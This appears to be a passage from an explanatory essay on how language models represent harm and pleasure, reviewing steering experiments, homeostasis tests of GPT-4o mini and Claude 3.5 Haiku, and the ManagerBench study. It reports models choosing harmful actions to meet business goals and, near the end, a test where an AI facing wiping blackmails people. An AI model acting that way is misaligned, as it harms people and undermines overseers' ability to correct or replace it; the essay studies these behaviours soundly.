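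A model is less likely to be recalling published ratings when nobody asks it for a rating. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) located a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to pleasantness, and measured how far 44,728 English words lay along it. Their positions correlated at 0.71 with human ratings. The correlation for excitement was only 0.23, perhaps because a single word gives little information about how exciting a situation is.

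The results for sensations inside the body are more mixed. According to *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), models and people both rated "disgust" and "distress" as strongly connected with such sensations, but the models gave lower ratings than people to "leukemia" and "rabies". These words may make people think of pain or fear, whereas much of the writing about leukaemia concerns diagnosis and treatment. This explanation would fit the prediction, but it is based on only a few words.

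### Knowing what hurts and acting on it

A language model can learn from text to judge harm fairly accurately and still choose harmful actions. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models chose between an action that achieved a business goal but harmed people and a safer one that did not achieve the goal. When asked to compare the two on a seven-point scale, the models broadly agreed with people about which was more harmful, but many still chose the harmful action.

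In 2024 Keeling and colleagues devised a game to test whether descriptions of pain and pleasure influence a model's choices. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. In one version, the prompt says that choosing 3 will cause the model pain, and in another that choosing 2 will give it pleasure. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports that most models gave up points more readily to avoid pain than to gain pleasure, and that Claude 3.5 gave up points only to avoid pain.

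These models may have followed a human rule in a situation it doesn't fit. A person should usually give up a point to avoid severe pain, but a sentence in a prompt can't hurt a model that feels nothing. A model that learned the rule from text and has no body also lacks the evidence that would show whether the rule applies to it.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, while it played this game. They averaged the model's internal activity over the pleasure prompts, subtracted the average over the pain prompts, and added the resulting pattern back at different strengths. Small amounts had no effect. Without the pattern, the model's average preference corresponded to a 78% chance of choosing 2 if the only options were 2 and 3. The strongest push towards pleasure raised this to about 90%, and the strongest push towards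 pain lowered it to about 42%.

The last result is odd because the model almost always avoided 3 when choosing it came with pain, so a push towards pain should have made it choose 2 even more. This is probably because the pain prompts attached a consequence to 3 and the pleasure prompts attached one to 2. The pattern may therefore partly represent which number had a consequence. Swapping the numbers in half of the prompts would separate this from the difference between pain and pleasure.

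Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided this problem by using places with meaningless names. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They averaged a model's internal activity over short passages about good states, such as relief and contentment, and subtracted the average over passages about bad ones, such as dread and distress.
2. The model "visited" two zones, with names like K7 and M2, six times each and wrote a few sentences about every visit.
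3. They had the model process the same text again, and added the good or bad pattern only during the passages about one zone.
4. They switched the pattern off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

The visible text was the same whichever pattern the researchers added, and only the intermediate results that the model stored while processing it differed. In five of seven models, a stronger good pattern made the model more likely to choose that zone, and a stronger bad pattern made it less likely. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone to avoid, so the pattern had not simply made the model more likely to say one name. Random patterns of the same strength had much smaller effects.

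A learned value signal can therefore influence the model's choice between things it has never read about. But the signal was false, because nothing good or bad had happened in either zone. The experiment does not show that the signal is usually accurate.

The signal also differs from bodily feedback in whose state it represents. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them. In the three models they tested, adding the pattern to Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as adding it to the model's visits. It also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. The model seems mostly to have stored that the zone was good for anyone, whereas a hungry person can want lunch while knowing that a friend who has just eaten does not. However, when Maya and the model both made visits in the same conversation, the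 model gave somewhat more weight to its own.

To find out when this connection with choice develops, the researchers compared versions of one model, OLMo 2, from different stages of its training. The base model already had almost the same pattern for good and bad states as the finished model, but the pattern hardly affected its choices. The effect became strong only when the model trained on preferences between answers. Perhaps a model learns what is good and bad by predicting text, but needs preference training to choose the good. However, the base model also hardly reacted to cheerful or gloomy descriptions of the zones that it could read directly, so it may just have been bad at answering questions about what to choose, as base models often are.

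In the final experiment, OLMo 2 could use a tool to remove an unexplained "adjustment" to its activity. It removed the strongest bad pattern in about 35% of rounds, compared with about 7% for random patterns and 4–5% for good ones. It did not reliably seek the good pattern. Berg and Kaiser do not claim that the model felt anything. The model's behaviour might also come from stories, since the bad pattern makes a model write that things are going badly, and people in that position often press "reset".

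### Two levels to keep steady

An animal has to keep meeting its needs for as long as it lives. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could do this in a simple simulation. The prompt described an agent with one or two internal levels, each with a target, like the set points in the homeostatic models. At every step the language model read the current levels and chose how much to consume for each. It then read its rewards, which were lower when a level was too far above or below its target.

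GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each completed ten runs of 100 steps on every task. Both largely succeeded with one level. With two, they often did well at first and then kept consuming for a level that was already too high. In another task, the models divided ten units per step between two stocks, A and B, and each further unit in a stock was worth less than the one before. The best strategy was to keep the stocks balanced, but the models often put everything into one. These are some of the failed runs:

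| Model | Task | Runaway pattern from | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | two levels | step 31 | A 3 above target, B 10,978 above |
| GPT-4o mini | two levels | step 42 | A 5 above target, B 227 above |
| GPT-4o mini | two levels | step 67 | A 3 above target, B 131 above |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | two stocks | step 11 | A 1,076, B 154 |
| GPT-4o mini | two stocks, with a hint to balance them | step 6 | A 125, B 1,105 |

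Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not give overall failure rates. In a companion post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averaging the runs would hide failures that start at different steps and affect different levels. They also say that some runs stayed on course to the end, and that the hint to balance the stocks helped a lot.

They also say that models usually do not recover once they go wrong. For the internal levels, this is partly due to the design. In the runs they print, a level changes only by the amount consumed plus a random shift of a few units, and the model cannot consume a negative amount. After a large overshoot, it can only stop consuming and wait for the random shifts to lower the level. But the design doesn't explain the first run in the table, in which B was already 287 units too high at step 28 and the model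 later consumed up to 325 more units in a single step.

Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that language models have an underlying tendency to maximise one thing without limit. They also suggest that a model may start to copy its own earlier answers. The printed runs seem to fit this second explanation better. In the first run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, as if continuing a number series. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its ten units 6–4, 7–3, 8–2 and 9–1 before settling on 10–0. In a task about harvesting food, GPT-4o mini repeated the harvests 2, 3, 4 over and over, a pattern that does not maximise anything. Researchers could check this explanation by showing the model the levels from step 60 in a new conversation, without its earlier answers. If it then chose correctly, copying would be the main problem.

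The models failed because their choices did not reliably depend on their readings. They had feedback, since they could read both their levels and their rewards at every step, and they seemed to have the idea of a target, because they handled one level well. A thermostat's output does depend reliably on its reading, and it does the same job for years without any knowledge of what is good or bad. An agent that needs bodily feedback when it chooses therefore also needs something that keeps its choices tied to that feedback throughout the task.

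The experiments cover only two small models from 2024. Current agents complete much longer tasks and can learn the rules of new games from the results of their moves, so they may well pass the same tests. Repeating the experiments with current agents would be cheap.

### Writers with bodies

All the text behind these results comes directly or indirectly from people with bodies. Claude wrote the advice and stories that Anthropic used, but Claude had learned from human writing, so any bodily experience in them was at least third-hand. The fall in blackmail is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to behave better without suffering consequences itself, but it doesn't show that the model could have learned this if nobody had ever suffered them.

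People have been blackmailed and have written about how much harm it does, but nobody who contributed to the original training text had been in the other part of the blackmail test's situation, that of an AI about to be wiped. Claude could learn about that only from what people had imagined, much of it science fiction about AIs that behave badly. Anthropic responded by adding more imagined cases, with better behaviour. This seems to have worked by extending ordinary human ethics to a new kind of agent, a form of generalisation that no bodily signal would have supplied. It could go wrong where an AI's situation differs from a person's in a way the writers did not think of.

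Researchers could remove every passage about pain, hunger, taste and illness from one model's training text, and remove the same amount of text about another subject for a comparison model. If the first model was much worse at judging harm in new situations, that would show how much the comparison model relied on written accounts of bodily experience. If the two did equally well, the result would be harder to interpret, because bodies have shaped almost everything people write. For example, a building code may never mention pain, but it requires handrails because people have fallen down stairs. Researchers can't remove this influence by training a model on the writing of beings that never had bodies, because no such writing exists.
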